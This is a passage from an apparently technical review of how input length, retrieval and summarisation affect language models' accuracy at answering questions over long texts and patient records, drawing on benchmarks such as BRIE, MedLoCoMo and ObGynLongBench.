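Finding one sentence may also be the task that length harms least. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact perfectly in texts of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Each length had only 30 trials, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

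Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, found a similar contrast in much shorter texts. When they lengthened the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that one passage answers, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require linking passages. The second drop is hard to interpret because they kept only a 256-token window around the answer, which may have left out the other passage that the question required. With so little text, a model can often guess the answer from the few names in it, and added passages make guessing harder.

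### Larger and newer models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, with blank space between the evidence and the question. These are the changes at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

| Model | Adding numbers | School mathematics | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 | | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

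Du and colleagues give two different version numbers for Claude. This section omits Claude's addition scores because they are identical to its programming scores at every length, which is probably a copying error.

Most of the changes are small, and Gemini even improved at mathematics. The exception is Claude's score on MMLU, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Du and colleagues don't explain this drop. Random guessing would still score about 25%, so many of Claude's replies probably didn't contain a valid option. Claude may have replied that the problem was missing, for example, since 30,000 blank tokens separated the problem from the options. If it had chosen an option for only 18% of the questions, with its usual accuracy on those, it would have scored 14.6%. Du and colleagues do mention that commercial models occasionally refused to recite evidence from long inputs, which fits this explanation,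 but confirming it would require checking Claude's replies.

The best evidence from newer models comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The complete problem came at the end, so the models didn't have to search for anything or connect distant passages.

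| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Change in amount of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |

Gemini's drop could be due to chance, but all five models did worse and wrote less reasoning before answering. On difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini's didn't change.

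The models don't seem to have misunderstood the task. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B briefly dismissed the plays as irrelevant. Its reasoning was shorter mostly because it did less checking after reaching a first answer.

A further experiment makes it likely that the extra text caused this. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in the input, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without them. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so only the surrounding text could explain the difference.

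Telling the models to check everything again helped, especially after the plays were removed. Gemma 4 31B reached 68.3% with the plays and 71.8% without them, close to its original 72.7%. Irrelevant text can therefore weaken inference even when there is nothing to retrieve. Gemini, the strongest of the five models, lost the least on both the mathematics and the science questions, so the strongest models of December 2026 may lose very little. Even so, a model could work out the invented patient's apixaban dose correctly from a short list but, when the same facts come with 400 notes, skip the check that would have caught a mistake.

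### Reciting the evidence before answering

If length itself lowers accuracy, a model should do better when it first copies out the evidence and then answers from the copy alone. Du and colleagues tested this with two prompts. The first asks the model to recite the relevant text. The second starts a new context containing only the recited text and the question.

This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the prompt included about 26,000 tokens of filler essays. Without filler, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained less, with its score on questions that require several documents rising by two to four points at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

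The method works only if the first step finds all the relevant facts. A model asked about the invented patient's bleeding risk might recite the 2021 bleed but leave out the naproxen. The second step could not then include the naproxen, whereas a model with the full record might still notice it. Du and colleagues report that the smaller open models did worse on the document questions with this method than without it because retrieval failed.

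*RecaLLM* (2026) trains models to copy passages word for word as they reason, with a constraint that prevents misquotation. Its developers had noticed that models retrieved a value less reliably after solving a mathematics problem than when asked for it directly. They report better results on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

However, *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) finds that accuracy was lower when a model's reasoning repeated more of a 64,000-token input, even for Claude Opus 4.5. This is a correlation, and models may copy more when they are stuck on a hard problem. A useful recitation has to be selective, which again requires the model to recognise what is relevant.

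### Cutting text without cutting evidence

An experimenter can also approach the question from the other side, by shortening a long input. The danger is that the cut removes the evidence. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, compared two ways of reducing an input to a quarter of its length. One removes the middle, whatever it contains. The other keeps every relevant fact and removes only irrelevant text. The first test was BABILong, which hides simple statements about people and objects in the text of novels. These are the percentages of correct answers to 240 questions:

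| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 16 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72–73 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92–93 | 31 | 95 |

Removing the middle of the input kept all the facts for fewer than 1% of the questions, so the resulting drop in accuracy reflects missing facts and does not show that models need long inputs. When the shortened input kept all the facts, the two weaker models did better than with the full input, and the two stronger ones did about the same. In a second test, on long lists of links between points, removing irrelevant links did not significantly change accuracy for any of the four models.

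Opus scored 72%, which left plenty of room to improve, so Arjmandi's claim that it had reached its ceiling does not explain why shortening the input didn't help. The results by question type suggest another explanation. On questions that require two facts, Opus scored 90% when the text contained only the facts, 35% to 40% with 32,000 tokens, and 35% when that input was cut to a quarter of its length. On questions that require one fact, it scored at least 95% in all three conditions. Each score is based on only 20 questions, but the results are consistent with 8,000 tokens of a novel being enough to disrupt the harder task. If so, cutting the input from 32,000 tokens to 8,000 would not help, even though length, or the distraction that comes with it, does harm.

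Accuracy also depends on how much text accompanies the answer. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) varied this amount in biomedical questions about neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's, while holding the irrelevant but similar documents constant at about 20,000 tokens. The shortest version of the evidence gave only the answer, and the longest added a database query and the rows it returned. With the longest version, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 48% to 73% and GPT-4o from 77% to 98%. Without the irrelevant documents, both models scored 96% or more with the longest version.

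Position mattered more for short evidence. When the evidence was near the end instead of at the start, Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% to 33% with the short version, but only from 84% to 65% with the long version. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that longer evidence stands out more because it contains more relevant words. A database query also repeats much of the question, so the models may have benefited from this overlap rather than from the length itself.

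The questions, the other documents and the models stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the improvement. The documents weren't patient records, but patient records also contain both short and long pieces of evidence. The invented patient's latest creatinine is a single line, while the discharge summary may describe the 2021 bleed over several paragraphs. A longer record could therefore lower accuracy more on questions about the creatinine than on questions about the bleed.

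### Longer patient records

Few clinical studies change the length of a record and nothing else. The closest is by Liu and colleagues, who also planted unsupported diagnoses in hospital records. They added redundant notes to the records of 300 real hospital stays and had a model summarize each stay. Adding text copied from earlier notes, or standard boilerplate, changed the quality of the summaries very little, even at the largest amount tested, which doubled the record's length.

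Adding summaries written by another model did more harm than adding copied snippets of the same length. At the highest dose, a model judge rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with the added summaries than with the snippets. Quality didn't drop when a model reworded copied notes without changing their content, so the content of the added notes mattered more than who or what wrote them.

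This is causal evidence that extra text in a real record can be nearly harmless, but it has two weaknesses for question answering. First, copied notes repeat some of the evidence, which may offset any harm from the added length, although that wouldn't explain the boilerplate result. Second, the same kinds of quality score did not detect the planted diagnoses, so they could also miss the loss of a single fact that a doctor might ask about.

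*ObGynLongBench*, the benchmark of pregnancy histories, includes a second controlled comparison. A search program picked ten excerpts for each question, which cut the average input from about 31,000 tokens to 4,300. Three Qwen3.5 models averaged 58.9% with the excerpts and 59.6% with the full record, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because the questions were the same, the comparison shows the causal effect of the whole search procedure, but not of length alone. The excerpts may have helped accuracy by being short and hurt it by leaving out evidence, as in the test on novels.

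The other clinical results compare different patients. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave models the complete records of 183 patients from breast cancer care, with 1,664 questions about matters such as the type of tumour and the treatment. The records ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The researchers divided the questions into four equal groups by record length:

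| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |

Poro's accuracy collapses on the longest records because they exceed its context window of 8,192 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B gave about 15 wrong answers out of 416 on the shortest quarter of records and 26 on the longest, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop for R1-Distill-Llama-70B is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

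Saukkoriipi and colleagues warn that even a real difference between the four groups wouldn't prove that length caused it, because the groups contain different patients and questions. This is a serious concern because they asked about cancer treatment only for patients with confirmed invasive cancer, and the other patients probably have shorter records. One of the treatment questions, whether the patient had therapy before surgery, was the hardest in the study, with an average accuracy of 63% across the models. The quarter with the longest records may simply contain more questions like that one.

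*ObGynLongBench* has the same limitation. Across four groups of increasing record length, the accuracy of its 17 models fell steadily, as did a model judge's ratings of how well six of them used the evidence. The benchmark's developers take this as a sign that models find it harder to identify and use evidence in longer records. But a pregnancy record only grows, so the longest records come from decisions late in pregnancy. All 17 models also did worse on a patient's later decisions than on the first, by 5.4 points on average. Later decisions may require more evidence or harder rules, which would lower both accuracy and the ratings even if length did no harm.

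The benchmark's developers could check this by comparing evidence-only scores across the four groups, since the evidence lists leave out the rest of the record. If models also do worse on the lists from long records, the questions about those records are harder. If evidence-only scores stay level while full-record scores fall, the drop must come from working with the longer record.

Even then, the effect of more tokens would be hard to distinguish from the effect of more misleading material. Separating them would mean removing unrelated notes from one patient's record while keeping the evidence and the question the same. For a real record, someone would first have to decide which notes are unrelated. If the question were about bleeding risk, they could wrongly delete an orthopaedic note about a sore knee because they missed its mention of naproxen, which increases that risk.

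## What do models miss when an answer is spread across many notes?

The facts needed for a full answer about the invented patient's bleeding risk are spread across more than one document. Researchers need a score that counts these facts one by one, such as fact recall, to measure how much of the answer a model leaves out.

### Questions at the point of admission

Cahoon and colleagues measured fact recall on the 508 questions in their benchmark, BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs). The setting is a doctor who is admitting a patient to hospital and has to learn the patient's history quickly. At admission, the doctor writes a History and Physical note, which records the patient's complaint and the relevant history. The questions start from this note because it is a good guide to what the doctor wanted to know, but the answers have to come from earlier notes.

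Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. It first broke the earlier notes into single dated facts and merged the duplicates, which cut the text to about a third of its length. It then used these facts and the admission note to draft 15 questions per patient, each with an answer and a list of supporting facts. Some questions concerned one event, and others required combining several facts or points in time. The model then kept ten that were relevant to the admission and covered different topics.

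The draft questions were more detailed than what a doctor would type into a chat window, so Gemini also wrote a more natural version of each. The tested models received the natural versions, but the reference answers stayed the same. This probably lowered their scores a little, because a looser question makes it less clear which details the answer should include.

Fifteen physicians then checked 675 questions against the patients' records, with two reviewers per question. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 73% realistically phrased, and they could rewrite the awkward ones. They found 92% of the answers consistent with the record and 90% complete. The final set contains the 508 relevant questions whose answers at least one reviewer judged correct and complete.

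The two reviewers disagreed about completeness for 116 answers, and a sample of 50 disputed entries suggests that they mostly differed over how much detail to include. A competent doctor might therefore also have left out some of the facts that models are penalized for missing.

### What the answers left out

Of the 508 questions, 276 concern one event and 232 draw on several encounters. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models, the newest released in spring 2026. When the models read the most recent notes directly, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest fact recall, at 0.78. Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen 3.5 reached about 0.74, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and GPT-5.4 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 0.43. Across all models and ways of supplying the record, recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, so even the best combination missed more than a fifth of the facts.

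Invented facts were rare, and the record supported 99.2% of the sampled statements. The main fault was omission, which Cahoon and colleagues argue may be more dangerous than invention. A doctor who doubts a statement can look it up, but can't tell from a fluent answer that a fact is missing. To notice the gap, the doctor would have to read the record, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

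Models left out more when the answer drew on several encounters. When they read recent notes directly, their average recall was 0.12 lower on these questions than on questions about one event. One of these questions was about the earlier rashes, and their treatment, of a stem cell transplant patient who came in with a worsening facial rash. The doctors feared that the virus that causes chickenpox and shingles had spread through the patient's body.

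Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did not mention that earlier treatment with clotrimazole, an antifungal, and metronidazole, an antibiotic, had helped. The patient also had a chronic, dose-dependent rash linked to the leukaemia drug ponatinib. None of the models mentioned the dose effect, and GPT-5.4 left out ponatinib altogether. A doctor reading these answers would have found it harder to tell the old rash from a new and possibly dangerous one.

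Recall also varied by subject, averaging 0.76 on questions about imaging and diagnostic tests, 0.68 on those about a patient's other illnesses, and 0.67 on those about how a disease had progressed. A scan usually has one report, while a chronic illness comes up in dozens of notes, each of which may add something or repeat the last. The same pattern appeared among the multi-note questions alone, so the spread of evidence doesn't fully explain it.

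Recall also fell when the evidence was old. On the 63 questions whose earliest fact lay more than 180,000 tokens back, recall was 0.16 lower than on the other questions when models filled their context windows with recent notes, and 0.25 lower when the input was capped at 180,000 tokens. For example, even with a full context window, GPT-5.4 couldn't describe how doctors had planned to manage a patient's first atrial fibrillation, because the note was outside the window. Recall didn't drop significantly for the methods that search the whole record, though 63 questions are too few to rule out a small drop.

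None of this seems to depend on models having seen the questions before. Cahoon and colleagues generated 1,000 new questions from patients admitted in 2026, which physicians did not check, and ran Qwen 3.5 27B on them. Its recall was 0.70, compared with 0.73 on the original set, and it had trouble with the same kinds of question. However, all the patients came from one health system, and the benchmark uses only notes, so it leaves out facts that appear only in the laboratory data.

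### From one admission to several

*MedLoCoMo* shows a much larger drop than BRIE. Its source is MIMIC-IV, but the models don't read the notes. For each hospital admission, Qwen3-235B turned the discharge summary, radiology reports and coded data into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. The 100 patients have about 30 admissions each, and the benchmark has 17,892 questions. Half concern one admission and half concern several, and a third of each half have no answer in the conversations. These are the percentages of correct responses, with a model judge grading the answerable questions:

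| Model | Answerable, one admission | Answerable, several admissions | Unanswerable, one admission | Unanswerable, several admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 31.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 44.0 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 37.2 | 12.9 | 56.4 | 72.9 |

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, lost 48.5 points when the evidence was spread over several admissions. Part of the contrast with BRIE comes from the scoring. In BRIE, an answer with four of five facts gets a recall of 0.8, while in *MedLoCoMo* an incomplete answer can count as wrong, so each additional admission adds another chance of failure. If GPT-5.1 got each admission's share of an answer right 88.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would get roughly 73% of the questions across admissions right,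 since about 59% of them draw on two admissions, 28% on three and 13% on four or more. It actually scored 39.9%, so this effect leaves most of the drop unexplained.

The two halves also contain different kinds of questions. Questions about one admission ask for a medical explanation or the reason for a treatment. Questions about several admissions ask how an illness progressed, how two admissions compare or how often something happened. GPT-5.1 scored 45.1% on progression, 35.7% on comparison and 34.1% on frequency. To count how often a patient had pneumonia, a model has to check all 30 admissions, including those without it. Comparison questions can have several good answers, but the reference contains only one.

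Caution may account for another part. The judge marks a reply wrong if it only says that an answerable question can't be answered. Qwen3.5-27B declined 92.3% of the unanswerable questions across admissions and got 31.3% of the answerable ones right. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B declined only 39.0% but got 44.6% right. The larger model probably often declined questions that did have an answer, since it does better on single admissions and is unlikely to be worse at combining evidence. GPT-5.1 may have done the same. Counting how often each model declined answerable questions would settle this.

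*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, a later study from October 2026, gives another reason to distrust the exact size of the drop. It used 1,000 of the same questions with a different judge and different instructions. GLM-4-9B, a small model from 2024, scored 55.9% on progression, 58.7% on comparison and 47.6% on frequency when it read the full history. It beat GPT-5.1's published scores on all three, although GPT-5.1 is a far stronger model. Either the judge was more lenient or GPT-5.1 lost points by declining to answer. The choice of judge matters, since the study's two judges agreed on only 78.7% of answers. GLM-4-9B still did much worse across admissions (54%) than within one (77%), but its drop was half the size of GPT-5.1's.

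The conversations are another limitation. *MedLoCoMo* reports that people checked about 50 conversations and 300 questions against the source data and found no faults. But the conversations are in plain sentences, without the abbreviations, pasted medication lists and half-finished notes of a real record, and probably without much of its repetition. Doctors also don't normally learn a patient's history by reading transcripts of 30 hospital stays. The selection favoured patients with the most admissions, so the results describe unusually complicated histories.

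### When the record has no answer

The unanswerable questions in *MedLoCoMo* closely resemble the answerable ones. The model that generated them kept the clinical topic and changed just enough that the conversations no longer supported an answer. For the invented patient, such a question might be "Why did the doctors stop apixaban in 2021?" The patient had a bleed and stopped an anticoagulant that year, but the drug was warfarin. A model that finds the right passage but doesn't detect the wrong drug will answer "because of a gastrointestinal bleed".

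As with RadQA, a model can score well on unanswerable questions by declining everything, so this score is meaningful only alongside the score for answerable questions. Gemma3-27B declined 33.3% of the unanswerable questions about one admission and 72.7% of those about several. It is unlikely to have recognised false premises better when it had more admissions to check. It probably became more willing to decline any question that looked hard.

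The form in which a model receives the record also affects its answers. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters correctly handled an average of 14.8% of the unanswerable questions when given the full history, and 33.5% when given only short facts that another model had extracted from it. However, their accuracy on answerable questions was 50.2% with the extracted facts, compared with 61.9% with excerpts from the conversations. The differences between models were even larger. With the extracted facts, Mistral-7B handled 62.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly and Qwen3-8B 18.5%.

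In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) found something similar with stronger models. Their benchmark turns the MIMIC-IV data of 385 patients into conversations and has 6,271 questions, 1,500 of them unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 75% of the unanswerable questions when given the full history and 93% when given only the last visit. A longer history contains more near matches, which may lead a model to answer. With only the last visit, however, Sonnet found just 12% of the laboratory values it was asked for.

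With no history at all, Claude Haiku 4.5 probably declined the unanswerable questions in words that the scorer didn't accept. It got 0% on them, as if it had made up an answer every time, but it also got 1% on four-option questions about treatment, where guessing would give 25%. It must have refused to choose an option on the treatment questions.

The person who writes a benchmark from real records may not know whether a question has an answer. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) points out that the reference answers for real records contain only what someone wrote down, so evaluators can't tell a model's failure from a gap in the record. For example, if no note mentions a stroke, the patient may never have had one, or another hospital may have treated it.

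*CliniCARE-Bench* also distinguishes two reasons for withholding a verdict. The first is missing data, as when the record has no recent weight for the apixaban rule, and the second is medical ambiguity, where doctors could reasonably read the available data either way. The difference matters to a clinician because a nurse can weigh the patient, but searching the record further won't resolve a real disagreement. LongMedBench also uses long MIMIC-IV histories but doesn't score whether a model declines when it should, according to the comparison of benchmarks in *CliniCARE-Bench*.

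### Does searching the record help?

If a model overlooks facts in a long input, a search program that removes most of the text might help. In BRIE it did for the weaker models. This table gives average fact recall for four models, with some values calculated from the differences that Cahoon and colleagues report:

| Model | Recent notes | Keyword search | Semantic search | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
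| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78 | | | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.61 | |

Semantic search, the dense retrieval described earlier, matches texts by meaning. Across all nine models, it matched or beat direct reading of the recent notes while using 69% fewer tokens. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cost of running the benchmark by 86% at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. It helped Flash Lite most, perhaps because that model had the most trouble with long inputs.

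However, no kind of search appeared to narrow the gap in recall between single-event and multi-note questions. Recall was 0.12 lower on multi-note questions with recent notes, 0.13 lower with semantic search, 0.14 lower with keyword search and 0.20 lower with the search agent. The agent's figure isn't quite comparable, because only the two Claude models ran as agents, while the other figures average all nine models.

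The results on *MedLoCoMo* point the same way. Its developers tried a keyword search that picks whole admissions for Gemma3 models, and *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* tried a mixture of conversation excerpts and extracted facts. These are the changes in accuracy on answerable questions, in percentage points, compared with the full history:

| Model | Method | One admission | Several admissions |
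|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | Keyword search | +14 | +2 |
| Gemma3-12B | Keyword search | +9 | +4 |
| Gemma3-27B | Keyword search | +11 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Excerpts and facts | +14 | +6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Excerpts and facts | +6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Excerpts and facts | +6 | 0 |

All six models gained more on questions about one admission than on questions about several. A likely reason is that one good excerpt may be enough to answer the first kind, whereas a comparison of three hospital stays fails if the search misses one of them. Search programs also score each excerpt separately against the question, so when they have found a passage about one case of pneumonia, the scoring doesn't account for the still-missing passage about the next case.

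The table leaves out Mistral-7B, the fourth model in the October study, because with the full history it produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions. Including it would make search look far better than it is, raising the mixed method's average advantage over the full history from about four points to 18. Mistral may have failed because the histories didn't fit in its context window of 32,000 tokens. The study estimated the average history at 35,000 tokens, but *MedLoCoMo* counted 74,500 for practically the same text. Qwen3-8B had a window of the same size, so much of the "full" history probably didn't fit, which would inflate its gains from search. GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.2-3B give a fairer comparison because their windows were 128,000 tokens.

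The October study shows that taking only the latest part of a history is risky. With 7,000 tokens of the most recent conversations, Qwen3-8B answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence lay within the last few admissions, but only 36% when it lay more than 20 admissions back. With the same number of tokens, the mixed method answered 61% of the questions that relied on that older evidence correctly.

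### Why search agents did well in one test and badly in another

On the pregnancy histories of *ObGynLongBench*, a search agent was the best method. Three Qwen3.5 models averaged 59.6% when they read the full record and 64.2% when they searched it as agents. This gain of about 4.6 points has a margin of error of 1.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was largest, at 5.7 points, on questions that need evidence from earlier visits. In BRIE, by contrast, models had lower recall as agents than when they were given recent notes, by 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

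The agents in BRIE and *ObGynLongBench* used different search tools. The BRIE agent searched by keyword, and its results showed only the first 100 characters of each note. An agent looking for earlier rashes would have had to guess every word a doctor might have used, such as "erythema" or "dermatitis". The *ObGynLongBench* agent used semantic search, which returned whole excerpts, and had up to 20 turns to try different queries. Cahoon and colleagues list keyword search as a limitation of their agent and recommend testing richer tools.

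The answer format probably mattered too. *ObGynLongBench* is multiple choice, so the agent can use the options to guide its search and stop once it has enough to choose one. In BRIE, every missing fact lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.7's average of about four turns may be enough to choose between two delivery dates but too few to find every rash in several years of notes.

Finally, the models started from different levels. Claude Opus 4.7 was already the best direct reader in BRIE, so replacing its reading with a keyword search could easily lose more than it gained. The Qwen3.5 models are much smaller and ran without their reasoning mode. Working as agents let them reason in steps, which they could not do when reading the record in one pass. Some of the 4.6 points may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from search. Running both agents on both sets of questions would show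 which of these differences matters most.

### Does the best method depend on the question?

AlMannaa and colleagues compared full records with RAG by type of question. They took the 185 questions from EHRNoteQA with more than 8,000 tokens of notes and had Gemini 3 Flash sort them into four types. For each question, they then combined three scores to decide which method gave the better answer. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

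| Type of question | Questions | Full record better | RAG better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | 41 | 22 | 15 |
| Clinical nuance, such as condition at discharge | 47 | 13 | 29 |
| Specific facts, such as a drug or a value | 93 | 42 | 42 |
| Absent information | 4 | 1 | 3 |

They conclude that retrieval is the better default for long histories, but not for questions about change over time, because splitting notes into excerpts breaks the sequence of events. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the exception is weak, since a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good. The 29 to 13 split on clinical nuance is less likely to be chance, and four questions on absent information are too few to support a conclusion. The models tested were from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, and stronger models may miss less in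 a long record.

Another of their results fits the idea that sequence and context matter. On EHR-DS-QA, where each question concerns one note, short excerpts worked best. On EHRNoteQA, where the evidence can span several discharge summaries, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.9 for correctness with all the notes of longer records, 64.0 with ten excerpts, and 72.7 with five excerpts each replaced by the whole note it came from. A whole discharge summary includes what happened before and after the matching passage, and questions about several stays often concern those events. These scores are the best of several settings, though, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

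Summaries also shorten the record, but they can remove the link a question depends on. Before any summarising, Wang and colleagues inserted sentences in which a physician attributes a finding to a particular illness. They then asked the models whether the history contained the attribution. With a 500-token summary or either of two "memory" programs, which store a history as a set of short notes, the models recovered at most 5.3% of the inserted links. In the invented patient's case, a summary might mention both the bleed and the warfarin but omit that the bleed led doctors to stop the warfarin.

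*ObGynLongBench* reports a similar result for a summary that the model updates every seven days of the pregnancy. Compared with direct reading, the summary raised accuracy by 1.1 points on questions that need one finding and lowered it by 4.8 points on questions that need evidence from earlier visits. The model has to choose what to keep in the summary before it receives the question. Questions that need one finding usually concern something prominent, such as an abnormal test result, which a summary is likely to keep. But the summary may omit a normal blood pressure reading from the tenth week, which is needed to answer whether the patient's high blood pressure began before the twentieth.

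### Is a multi-note failure one of retrieval or of inference?

Some failures in BRIE are failures of retrieval. A patient came in with a cough and shortness of breath, and Claude Opus 4.7, reading the recent notes, missed a 2019 lung function test that showed severe obstruction. With semantic search, the same model reported it. Another question was about the latest bone marrow biopsy of a patient with myelofibrosis, a disease that scars the marrow. Reading the notes directly, the model contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed, but with search it correctly reported a normal result. Cahoon and colleagues state that the evidence was in the input both times. The model could use the evidence once search was added, so it had previously failed to find it among the repetitive notes.

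A third case is harder to classify. A patient had discomfort in the upper abdomen, and the question was about their history of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two alcohol-related episodes, in December 2020 and May 2022, but left out admissions in June and August 2022. During both, the patient had normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that normally rises in pancreatitis. The model may have overlooked these admissions, or it may have read both notes and left them out because it treated normal lipase as ruling out pancreatitis. The doctor needed them either way, because they show that the patient has had similar admissions without the usual sign of pancreatitis.

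Fact recall doesn't show whether the search program missed an omitted fact or the model received it and left it out. Cahoon and colleagues located the mentions of each supporting fact in the notes, so they could check which facts were among the 50 excerpts that the search program passed on. Better search would be the remedy if most of the omitted facts were missing from the excerpts, but it wouldn't help much if most were there.

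Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that inference fails too. One of their tasks is to look up a laboratory value on a given date. Another is to classify the trend in a value over two to five visits, both its direction and its size. They ran both tasks with the full conversations and with a table that lists the data visit by visit. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Single value, conversations | Trend, conversations | Single value, table | Trend, table |
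|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 38 | 89 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 26 | 89 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 35 | 92 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 47 | 92 | 41 |

Retrieval errors are not the main cause of the difference, though they could explain much of it in the results from the conversations alone. If errors are independent, a model that finds each value 81% of the time finds all five only 35% of the time. But every model found single values more easily in the table, so trends should have become easier too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92% of single values there, so it should have had all the values for at least two thirds of the trends, even if every trend involved five visits. It classified 41% of the trends correctly, fewer than with the conversations.

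The models must therefore have failed largely in how they used the values, though they may still be able to compare numbers. A model may call a creatinine that goes from 1.2 to 1.3 mg/dL "stable" when the benchmark defines it as "increased". A trend question may also be less explicit about which visits to compare than a lookup question with a date. Grading direction and size separately would show whether the models misjudge the trend or only use a different threshold for change.

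Training could help with this kind of question. TIMER (Cui et al., 2025) trains models on instructions about the timing of events across several encounters. But Wang and colleagues point out that TIMER doesn't link each answer to the place in the history that supports it. If a model trained this way classified more trends correctly, we still couldn't tell whether it had become better at finding the values or at comparing them.
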